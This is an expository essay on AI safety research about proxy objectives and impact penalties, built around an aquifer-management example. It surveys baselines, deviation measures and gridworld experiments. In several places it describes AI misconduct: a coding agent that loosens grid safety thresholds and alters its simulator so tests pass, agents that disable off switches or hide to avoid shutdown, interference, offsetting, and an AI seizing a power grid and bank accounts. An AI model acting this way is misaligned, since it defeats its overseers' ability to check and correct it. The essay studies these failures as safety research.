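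The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. In the example this happens at the best possible state, but it can happen much earlier. Suppose the system starts at about (1, 1, 1, 9.8), with a utility of 12.8. Revenue, engagement and diversity are equally sensitive there, and the designers can name only two of them. If they name revenue and engagement, the AI may take resources from diversity rather than from well-being, which has plenty to spare. Raising revenue to 1.1 this way lowers diversity to 0.89, a small net loss. A better state is available nearby, so this is not a local peak, but the designers cannot describe the way to it by naming two attributes to increase.

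Combining the remedies solves this. At each review, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI trades between them while holding the rest fixed. Starting from the same state, the designers first name revenue and well-being, which leads to (7, 1, 1, 7) and a utility of 16. They then name engagement and well-being, which leads to (7, 5, 1, 5) and a utility of 18, and finally revenue and diversity, which leads to (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this procedure always converges to the best feasible state for any number of attributes.

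A human could instead let the AI propose any change and veto those that make the whole worse. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, offer some evidence that a veto is not enough. They had teams of language-model agents plan routes for robots. Each agent was responsible for a few robots, and a central program checked every proposal against the total cost, so the shared plan never got worse. A three-agent team found collision-free plans in every run when its agents also received information about collisions with other agents' robots, but rarely without it, because a rejection doesn't show an agent what to try next. However, the central program could score any plan exactly, which nobody can do for the well-being of a community.

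### What the human has to know and see

The renewal remedy depends on a human who can rank the sensitivities of all L attributes at the current state. This requirement is hard to meet, since designers usually leave an attribute out because nobody can measure it. If they cannot tell that well-being has fallen from 7 to 3, they will not know when to name it. The model also has a single human with settled preferences, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty, irrationality and disagreement between people to later work.

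Even a complete list of attributes may not help if the weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Suppose people assign utility η or less to at least one state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Then there is a proxy of this kind that drives utility to η or below under strong enough optimization. In one of their examples, a restaurant AI's proxy includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the AI sacrifices satisfaction completely. In the recommender example, an AI could maximize revenue plus 0.01 times the sum of the squares of the other three attributes. This leads to (10, 0, 0, 0), where utility is 10, well below the 14.1 that the two-attribute proxy produced. Cross and colleagues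 prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

A related mistake is to reward something that people want only as a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to very poor results.

Small steps protect people only if the direction is right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a toy system that has five possible outputs. When a proxy overrates outputs that are rare at first, true reward climbs to about 0.67 as optimization increases and then drops to 0.40, much as in the recommender example. When another proxy overrates an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start. Even when the system can choose only from a narrow family of behaviors, it ends with a true reward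 of about 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87. Frequent reviews would still limit the damage in such a case if the reviewer noticed true reward falling.

Other work from 2026 gives reasons to expect incomplete directions to persist. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) assumes an agent that partly shares its designer's goals and partly follows its evaluation. Such an agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities but need not abandon them, a milder outcome than Theorem 1 predicts. Effort on a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one linked to it. But the number of qualities to check grows quickly as agents gain tools, because tools interact. If each tool adds one quality and one pair of tools in ten adds another, 20 tools bring 39 qualities and 100 tools bring 595.

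Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes. Specifying a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information, because the designer would have to identify acceptable outcomes for a huge range of circumstances. Their proof assumes that knowing how people judge one group of outcomes doesn't help predict how they judge the others, which is probably too pessimistic. They list continually updating the objective as a possible solution, but leave open when it would work.

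In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger most shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human sees the true state at every review. Here the next review would show fewer outages and every test passed, so the human would have no reason to change direction. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents gain more by degrading the evaluation than by doing the work, but their argument for this is only partial.

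Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the remedy works only if the AI does not interfere when the human adjusts the proxy. The speed limit also becomes harder to meet as the AI gets faster. An AI that changes the world ten times as fast needs ten times as many reviews for the same guarantee, and the human has to work out the sensitivities again at each one.

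## Worse than what? The past, inaction, or the last step

Someone who reviews an AI's work at intervals still has to decide what to compare each reading with. In the first aquifer example, that choice determined whether 95 units counted as a loss or a gain. Designers of impact penalties have mostly chosen among three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did through the previous step and then done nothing for one step. Researchers adopted the inaction baseline because the starting-state baseline gave agents a bad incentive, and some later switched to the stepwise version because the inaction baseline gave agents a different bad incentive.

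### The world as it was

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, since a designer only has to record the world once. Krakovna and colleagues found it in research on safe exploration, where a robot that learns by trial and error must be able to return to where it began. This baseline works well when the agent is the only source of change. When people also change things, the agent is penalized for their changes too, so it has a reason to prevent those changes.

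Suppose farmers outside the town draw on the same aquifer. An AI that is penalized for every unit below 100 can reduce the penalty by closing the farmers' wells. Researchers call this interference. Amodei and colleagues foresaw it in 2016, when they called a penalty on distance from the initial state "very naive".

Krakovna and colleagues built a test for it in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, moving one square each time the agent acts. The agent earns its reward at a goal square, which it can reach equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. The sushi is there at the start and will be gone once the customer eats it, so an agent penalised for its disappearance does better by knocking the dish off the belt, out of the customer's reach.

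A plain reward for keeping options open has the same fault. Suppose the agent can either let the customer eat or stop him for good, and gets a bonus at every step for the future tasks it could still complete. While the sushi is intact, the agent could immediately do any task that needs sushi, and could do any task that needs an empty plate one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets a larger bonus by stopping the customer unless tasks that need an empty plate are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need sushi.

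### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the world with one in which the AI never turned on. They imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI estimates how likely various futures are if the signal gets through and if it doesn't, and is penalized for the difference. The gas is needed because the second estimate would make no sense if the signal were certain to arrive. They also suggested sealing the AI in a box so that people could not see whether it was running and would behave the same way in both cases. Otherwise, the baseline would include engineers trying to switch the AI on again.

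Later researchers mostly settled for a simpler baseline, an agent that takes the "noop" action at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is slightly different, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, an idle AI in the pumping station still occupies the post the engineer used to hold.

The inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere. The farmers pump and the customer eats whether or not the agent acts, so these changes appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) gives a more exact criterion. If the designer removes the task reward and leaves only the reward for avoiding side effects, no policy should earn more reward than the baseline policy. An AI that gets no reward for selling water should leave the farmers' wells alone. The paper proves that its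 method meets this criterion in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

During training, however, the same pull towards doing nothing can be a problem. *RLVP* (2026) describes training in which agents lose reward for bad actions that a program can verify, such as running a destructive command. Early on, an agent may fail every attempt, so the penalty is often the only signal it can learn from. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop acting, so *RLVP* recommends never training on a penalty alone.

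Chance makes the inaction baseline harder to compute. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna imagined a person who has a 10 percent chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the agent compares the outcome with the average over all such days, the baseline is nine-tenths of a dish. The agent then gets the same penalty for letting a visitor eat the sushi as for destroying it on a day when nobody came. Krakovna would rather compare each day with what would have happened that same day if the agent had done nothing, keeping the visitor's arrival or absence the same. In a simulation, a programmer can do this by reusing the random numbers that generated the episode. Krakovna did not know how to do it in the real world.

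Lindner and colleagues are more worried about chaotic environments. If small disturbances change the weather, almost any action will make the world differ from any single imagined course of events, and an agent penalized for the difference will do nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty until the agent acts, it may be too low to prevent real damage. They suggest returning to probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, and averaging over all the disturbances that the agent did not cause. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had built such a penalty. Averages can also hide substitutions. An agent that stopped every visitor from eating the sushi, but destroyed it equally often on other days, would leave the probabilities unchanged.

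The best-known fault of the inaction baseline is offsetting. In a second gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent may keep receiving a penalty for as long as the vase survives. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The aquifer AI could have the same incentive. At 95 units, with a forecast of 90, it has saved 5 units, and if the baseline penalizes every deviation, the AI can lower its penalty by pumping them away.

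### One action at a time

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so an intact vase is the new default and the agent has no reason to put it back. The agent is penalized for each change only once, at the step when it earns any reward for that change.

This default lets the agent avoid being penalized for delayed effects. Suppose it puts a vase *on* the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. When the vase breaks a few steps after that, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the breakage is part of the default and the agent is never penalized for it.

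Researchers deal with this by adding inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, then compares the two futures instead of the two present states. The vase rides along the belt and breaks only in the forecast from the actual state, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

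### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in experiments published in 2018 and 2019. They combined each baseline with three deviation measures: unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline state), relative reachability (how many states have become harder to reach), and attainable utility (how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed). Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward expected from each action in each state and updates it with experience. They used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

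Each agent played 10,000 episodes. It chose actions at random at first, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and stopped for the last 1,000. A separate performance score, which the agent never saw, measured how well it did what the designers wanted. They scaled the score so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 meant interference, offsetting or some other damage. For each penalty they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, kept the one with the best performance over the last 100 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

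This procedure favours the penalties, because designers outside a toy world have no hidden score to use when tuning β. The failures are more informative than the successes, since a penalty failed only if none of the eight β values worked.

In the sushi environment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because its reward didn't depend on the sushi and it usually left it alone. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the score to 0, so these penalties caused the harm they were supposed to prevent. Unreachability avoided this only by accident. The agent can never get back to the exact starting state, so that penalty stays at its maximum whatever the agent does and doesn't affect its choices. Every penalty with the inaction or stepwise baseline scored close to 1.

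In the vase environment, the agent had 20 steps and earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Without a penalty it scored 0.98. The starting-state baseline did well here because the vase was intact at the start. With the inaction baseline, the outcome depended on which of eight versions of the deviation measure was used. Five made the agent put the vase back, and a sixth did so some of the time, probably because learning had not settled. The other two avoided this offsetting because they penalized only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty and had nothing to offset. With the stepwise baseline, all eight versions worked.

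A third environment tested whether agents would disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before they reached their goal. No agent with a starting-state penalty did so, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, three of the eight versions disabled it. The researchers had no stepwise results of their own for this test, because their shortcut for computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment. In a fourth environment, with a box that could get stuck in a corner, the choice of baseline made no difference.

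At the time, Krakovna took the results as a clear win for the stepwise baseline. By 2021 she had changed her mind, and she told AXRP that the vase test no longer excited her much. In its first version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. She had prevented this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with the vase a second time. She now thought the underlying fault was that the agent was rewarded for the act of rescuing the vase, when the designer wanted an unbroken vase. If so, the experiment is evidence of a flaw in the reward function at least as much as in the inaction baseline.

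### Passing the test every year

The toy environments last a few dozen steps at most, and the stepwise baseline has a weakness that appears over longer periods. Suppose the aquifer again stands at 100 and would lose 2 units a year without the AI. In year 1, the AI signs contracts to supply water to other towns from year 2 onward. The contracts raise the default loss (the loss in a year when the AI does nothing) from 2 units to 4. From year 2, the AI manages the pumps carefully and holds the loss to 3.

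| Year | Actual level | Level if the AI had skipped only that year's action | Level if the AI had never acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| 3 | 92 | 91 | 94 |
| 4 | 89 | 88 | 92 |
| 5 | 86 | 85 | 90 |
| 6 | 83 | 82 | 88 |

An inspector who uses the stepwise baseline without rollouts finds no fault in any year. In year 1 the water level is the same as it would have been if the AI had done nothing that year, and in every later year it is one unit higher. Yet after six years the town has 83 units of water, and it would have had 88 if nobody had ever switched the AI on.

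To see where the water went, write I(s) for the state that follows from state s after a year in which the AI does nothing. The change in any year is then the sum of two parts:

X(s_t) − X(s_{t−1}) = [X(s_t) − X(I(s_{t−1}))] + [X(I(s_{t−1})) − X(s_{t−1})]

The first bracket is the AI's own effect in that year, measured against doing nothing. The second is the change that inaction would have brought. X(I(s_{t−1})) appears once with each sign, so the equation holds for any measure and any policy. Added up over six years, the left side telescopes to the total change:

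X(s_6) − X(s_0) = (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) + (−2 − 4 − 4 − 4 − 4 − 4) = 5 − 22 = −17

The stepwise test counts only the +5. It leaves out the −22, although the AI is responsible for 10 units of that loss, since six years of inaction without the contracts would have lowered the level by only 12. The AI later recovered 5 of those 10 units, so the town ends up 5 units below where inaction without the contracts would have left it. An AI can pass the test indefinitely while the level falls, as long as it worsens the defaults by more than it later improves on them. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the contracts may have been the most profitable option in year 1.

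A rollout reveals the effect of the contracts in the year when the AI signs them. The level at the end of year 1 is 98 with or without the contracts. If the AI signs them and takes no further action, the forecast level in year 6 is 98 − 5 × 4 = 78, compared with 98 − 5 × 2 = 88 without them. The AI is therefore penalized for a 10-unit difference before the extra pumping has begun.

The result depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. The gap is zero at first and then grows by 2 units a year. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single future step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens later. If the contracts took effect in year 10, a six-year forecast would show no difference at all. Krakovna and colleagues instead use every future step and give later ones less weight. Applied to the water level, their formula gives

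(1 − γ) × (0 + 2γ + 4γ² + 6γ³ + …) = 2γ / (1 − γ)

if one ignores the fact that the aquifer eventually runs dry. With γ = 0.8 the contracts count as a loss of 8 units, but with γ = 0.5 they count as a loss of only 2. The discount factor therefore decides how seriously the AI has to take slow damage, and a designer might easily pick it for some other reason.

Lindner and colleagues object that a rollout assumes the agent acts once and then does nothing. A robot that wants to jump is penalized for the fall it would suffer if it made no attempt to land. The aquifer AI is likewise penalized for a fall to 78, although under its actual plan the level will be 83. They would prefer to forecast what the agent will really do next. The penalty would then be 5 units, which matches the plan's actual effect. But it would also depend on the AI keeping to that plan, which a forecast made in year 1 does not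 oblige it to do.

### The open door and the red light

Suppose the council uses rollouts and the AI signs the contracts anyway, because the gain from them outweighs the penalty. In year 2 it gets a chance to cancel them. Cancelling would restore the old default, which would surely please the council. But the contracts are now part of what happens when the AI does nothing, so cancelling doesn't reverse the earlier penalty. If the penalty covers every change, the AI is penalized again for cancelling.

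*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives two household examples of this. In one, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock things over or strangers may walk in. With a stepwise baseline, the open door becomes the default as soon as the agent has opened it, so the agent has no reason to close it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted and the door stayed shut, closing the door reduces the penalty.

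In the other, an agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B. It must accelerate to get going, and after that the car keeps its speed by default. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout at the start shows that the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing after accelerating, so the agent is penalized for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, running the light is the default and adds no penalty, while braking is a deviation and would probably add one. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the agent receives all of it at the start. If the penalty is too high, the agent will never set off, and otherwise it will set off with no further reason to brake.

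With the inaction baseline, the agent does have a reason to stop at the light, because the pedestrian would have crossed safely if the car had never moved.

Krakovna describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The same reset that keeps the agent from putting the vase back on the belt also keeps it from closing the door. Whether people want an effect undone depends on its role in the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, whereas rescuing the vase was the goal. None of the three baselines includes that information. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but encourages interference.

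She prefers to return to the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and rely on the task reward to protect the results that people want. In the vase environment, the designer would reward the agent at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for rescuing it. The agent would then lose more reward by breaking the vase than it would avoid in penalties. She thinks this is fair because a task reward can't be expected to cover everything the agent should leave alone, but it should specify the finished task.

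For cases where the designer cannot write such a reward, she proposes resetting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the comparison starts from a world with the vase off the belt. Before the rescue, the agent still has a reason to undo anything it did merely as a means. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, since rewarding every small step would turn the method back into the stepwise baseline. The designer still needs rollouts at each reset and at the end to catch delayed effects.

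The inaction baseline also complicates standard learning methods, because the agent has to know how many steps have passed, whereas the stepwise baseline requires it to know only the previous state. Krakovna suggests that the designer could draw one state at random from the forecast without the agent and use it as the baseline throughout, or that the agent could receive a single penalty at the start, based on how its whole plan compares with doing nothing. As she acknowledged in the discussion below the Vika post, comparing whole plans requires a complete model of the environment, while drawing a random state requires only a forecast of what happens when the agent is idle.

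Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward. If the reward for a finished task is large enough to prevent offsetting, it may also be large enough for the agent to ignore the harm in some finished states. Many tasks, such as running a pumping station, have no finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward as long as the task stays finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

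Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, raised a difficulty with large tasks. If an AI develops a cure for cancer, people are meant to live longer and do many things with the extra years. No designer could list these consequences in a reward function, and each one is a deviation from a world without the cure. Krakovna agreed that this was hard. She said resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task might help but "feels a bit hacky", and she considered the right baseline an open problem.

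Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could not offset anything that results from achieving its goal, but it could undo its other effects. It would have to leave the vase intact, because the vase's survival results from the rescue. It could still close the door it left open on the way to buy food, because the open door is not a result of buying food. Someone would have to supply the graph, though, and the idea applies most clearly to tasks with a definite goal.

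### Inaction at the wheel

All these proposals assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. Rohin Shah has objected that this assumption fails in traffic. If the default is that every driver does nothing at the next moment, as if unconscious, then the baseline is crashes everywhere and a huge traffic jam. Compared with that, each driver has an enormous effect on everyone else just by continuing to steer, although nobody would describe ordinary driving that way.

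A defender of the inaction baseline can reply that we should compare against a driver who never left the garage. Shah answers that the roads in that world are always empty, so by that comparison each of us would constantly be suffering from the presence of other cars. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, because a human life has no obvious equivalent to the first step of a simulated episode. Lindner and colleagues observe that when an AI takes over a moving car from a human driver, even the inaction baseline includes a crash.

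A bad default also lets real damage go unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Shah suggests comparing the agent's behavior with what people expected it to do. By this measure, normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver falling unconscious has a great deal. This matches how people talk about impact, and Shah offered it as an account of that, not as a way to prevent catastrophes. Using it as a rule for an AI would require a lot of information about people's expectations, which are hard to elicit and may be inconsistent even within one person. Krakovna and colleagues propose "following the road" as a better default for the car, but they concede that such a default is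 hard to define without knowing the task. Turner has suggested training a simple, less capable policy as the default.

The baseline could also be the present state instead of an imaginary world, as when a council checks each year's level against the year before. For the red light, a commenter below the Vika post similarly proposed comparing both braking and driving on with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner replied that he liked this baseline but that it gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. The agent is currently running and can prevent people from switching it off. If it lets them, it loses nearly everything it could otherwise achieve, which a penalty based on such abilities would count as a very large change.

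In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss a future-inaction baseline, which is the world where the agent does nothing from now on. Both futures the agent compares are still possible, so it never has to reconstruct a past that didn't happen. But if the agent is driving around a curve, doing nothing still crashes the car, and the agent still has to look far enough ahead to see delayed effects. Naiff and Goel therefore consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed period, say six years, and compares it with doing nothing for that period.

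Within such a window, the agent has a reason to undo its temporary effects, so it would close the front door. It has no reason to undo changes from before the window. Naiff and Goel count this as an advantage, because other people may have built on those changes. If a town has grown up around a canal, filling the canal in to restore the original landscape would do far more harm than leaving it.

The contracts show the limits of the compromise. With a six-year window that opens in year 1, the AI compares 83 units with 88 and is penalized for the difference. If it opens a new window a year later, when the level is 98, the contracts are already in force. Six years of inaction would then lower the level to 74, while the AI's careful management lowers it only to 80, so the AI passes easily and would pass again in each later window. The designer can catch the contracts only when the AI signs them,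 and only if the window extends past the date they take effect.

### An agent that ties its own hands

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the Vika post, argued that a penalty with a stepwise baseline makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up resources now to restrict its later choices. Outside special cases such as bargaining, this is a warning sign, because someone who controls the environment could get the agent to give up resources for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

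In his example, a robot gets a reward for walking to a blue button. There is also a red button, which the robot has no reason to press. The designer uses it only to measure impact. At each step, the robot receives a penalty for any increase or decrease in how quickly it could press the red button, compared with standing still.

Suppose the robot starts 7 squares from the red button, passes within 3 squares of it, and ends 7 squares away after 8 steps. Being able to press red in n steps is worth 0.9^n. This value rises from about 0.48 to 0.73 on the way in and falls back on the way out, so the penalty is about 0.25 each way, or 0.50 in total.

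Now suppose the robot has a free action that makes it unable to press red for the next 14 turns. If it takes that action, the earliest it could press the button is turn 15, which is worth about 0.21. The robot is penalized once for the drop from 0.48 to 0.21, or about 0.27. After that, it can press red equally soon whether it walks or stands still, so walking adds no penalty. The robot was never going to press red, but giving up the ability to do so for 14 turns reduces its total penalty by 0.23.

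The robot gains by changing the terms of the comparison, specifically what it would be able to do. The AI that signed the contracts did the same by changing what would happen if it did nothing.

However, the inaction baseline has the same problem in this example. It compares the robot's distance from the red button with the 7 squares there would be if the robot had never moved, so the robot gains by making sure that it cannot press red in fewer than 7 turns. Armstrong later traced the problem to penalties that depend on the agent's own possible actions. If the council bases the penalty on the water level itself, the AI gains nothing by limiting its own actions in this way. The contracts would still pass a one-step test, which is a separate fault.

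One formal reply is to describe the robot's restriction as a feature of the environment, as if someone had locked the red button. The penalty then depends only on the states before and after each action, and an agent that maximizes an ordinary reward of that kind is consistent by the usual definition. But the robot behaves exactly as before, though we would now say that it heads for a state in which the button is locked. Its penalty still depends on whether the lock is there, which is not what the designer wanted to measure. A more sympathetic reply is that self-restriction can be useful, since an agent that gives up abilities it doesn't need may be gaining only the narrow power that its task requires. That is true of the robot, but the designer didn't choose which abilities it would give up.

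Delegation also weakens these comparisons, because a penalty based on what the agent itself does or could do may miss what other agents do on its behalf.

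## Penalising losses only, or penalising every change

Once the council has chosen a baseline, it still needs a deviation measure, the formula that turns the difference between two worlds into a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give a general form that covers several of the main proposals:

D = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(now))

Here x ranges over the things the designer wants to track, Vₓ is how well a state does on x, and wₓ is a weight. The function f determines which differences count. With f(d) = max(d, 0), losses count in full and gains don't count. With f(d) = |d|, a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

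Suppose the council scores the aquifer on three uses (drinking, irrigation, and fishing in the springs) and gives each a weight of one third. Without the AI, the scores would be 8, 6 and 4.

| Plan | Scores | Penalty on losses only | Penalty on every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve fishing at the expense of the other uses | 7, 4, 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Improve fishing and leave the other uses alone | 8, 6, 10 | 0 | 2 |
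| Damage drinking and irrigation | 7, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty on losses is a directional constraint that the AI can break, but is penalised for breaking. The AI can raise any score without penalty, but a gain in fishing doesn't make up for a loss in irrigation. A penalty on every change discourages the AI from changing anything, for better or worse. Here the plan that only does damage even gets a smaller penalty than the plan that only does good, because the damage is the smaller change.

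### Counting what the agent can still reach

Unreachability tracks only how easily the agent could get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(now; baseline). With γ = 0.99, a change that takes five steps to undo costs about 0.05, while an irreversible change costs 1. With γ = 1, a change costs nothing if the agent is certain to be able to undo it eventually.

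But 1 is also the maximum penalty. An agent that has broken one vase can no longer return to the baseline, so it can break another ninety-nine without increasing the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent could push it back later, but would then be standing on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent return to the exact starting state, so both incurred the full penalty and the agent took the shorter one.

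Their remedy, relative reachability, looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

D = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so the route that pushes it there now gets a larger penalty. Agents with this penalty took the longer route and scored close to the maximum.

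Since gains can't cancel losses in this sum, the formula also penalises substitutions. An older measure, empowerment, measures how much control an agent has over its future, which depends roughly on how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about. If the agent replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment might not change, but relative reachability would still penalise the loss of every state that contains sushi.

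Counting states is an odd way to measure the size of a loss, though. A room with ten vases, each either intact or broken, has 1,024 possible states. If an agent can break vases but not mend them, breaking the first puts half of those states out of reach, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second raises it to 0.75 and the third to 0.875, while the tenth adds less than 0.001. The first vase adds slightly more to the penalty than the other nine put together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps based on human feedback, and a designer could use such weights to make the penalties for each vase more even.

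### Tracking goals instead of states

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks how well the agent could pursue various goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave their agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its task reward. For the ten vases, the set might contain ten functions, each rewarding the agent for keeping a particular vase intact. Each breakage then eliminates one of ten equal values, so the tenth destroys as much value as the first.

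Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of kind i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then devotes itself entirely to goal i. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ has the same role as β earlier. The division keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from mattering. It also makes each vase cost more than the one before. The first breakage costs a tenth of λ, but the tenth costs all of it, because only the vases that are still intact count in the divisor. In tasks that end at a goal worth 1 point, the division gives λ a natural scale. Ending the task ends every other opportunity too, so the fraction equals 1 and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

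Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one reward function per state, except that it counts only losses. Naiff and Goel add that the penalty based on future tasks is equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic environments.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary functions at random, so that each function assigned every state an arbitrary number between 0 and 1. They reasoned that abilities tend to rise and fall together. Somebody who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and a robot that breaks a factory's equipment makes it harder to achieve every goal for which it might have used that equipment. An agent that remains able to pursue thirty arbitrary goals will therefore probably remain able to pursue the one its designers meant but failed to write down.

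### Why penalize gains

Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing gains as well as losses, even though nobody minds an agent getting better at doing what people want, because an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown. Suppose engineers are about to shut down a faulty agent in a factory. If it does nothing, which is the baseline, it will soon be off and unable to pursue any goal, so its attainable value for every goal is zero. If it hides somewhere in the factory, those values stay high. Compared with the baseline, hiding produces only gains, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it, while a penalty on every change is as large as it can be.

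The comparison has to cover enough future steps. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary function that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. If the rollout continues until the shutdown, the penalty is the full 250.

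Turner has since put more weight on a general version of this argument. In the discussion below the Vika post, he said that an impact measure should above all stop advanced AI systems from seeking power on a catastrophic scale, and that the simplest workable design would keep the AI from gaining much power for itself. Suppose the aquifer AI takes control of the regional power grid and the town's bank accounts. This doesn't impair any use of the water, and it makes almost any goal easier for the AI to achieve. A penalty on lost options would therefore be zero, even though most people would be alarmed.

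Penalising every change means penalising helpful changes too. If the AI mends a leaking main, many goals that need water become easier to achieve, and the formula penalises this as much as damage of the same size. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising every difference can impede desirable change more than penalising only losses does. Their experiments with the inaction baseline found problems with both approaches. In the off-switch test, the agent disabled the switch under all three value-based measures that counted only losses, and under no other measure. In the vase test, every version that also counted gains made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt.

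The disagreement is partly about whose abilities the AI's attainable values are meant to measure. AUP uses them both as a stand-in for what people will be able to do, which should not fall, and as a measure of the AI's own power, which should not rise, so it has to penalize the absolute value of the change. A council that could measure the two separately would do better to penalize losses in the town's options and gains in the AI's power, but the AI can calculate its own options much more easily than the town's.

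### The AUP experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who paces back and forth, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. A score hidden from the agent gave 1 point for completing the task and deducted 2 for causing the side effect. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The researchers trained the auxiliary values over 6,000 episodes, usually with thirty random reward functions, and the main agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

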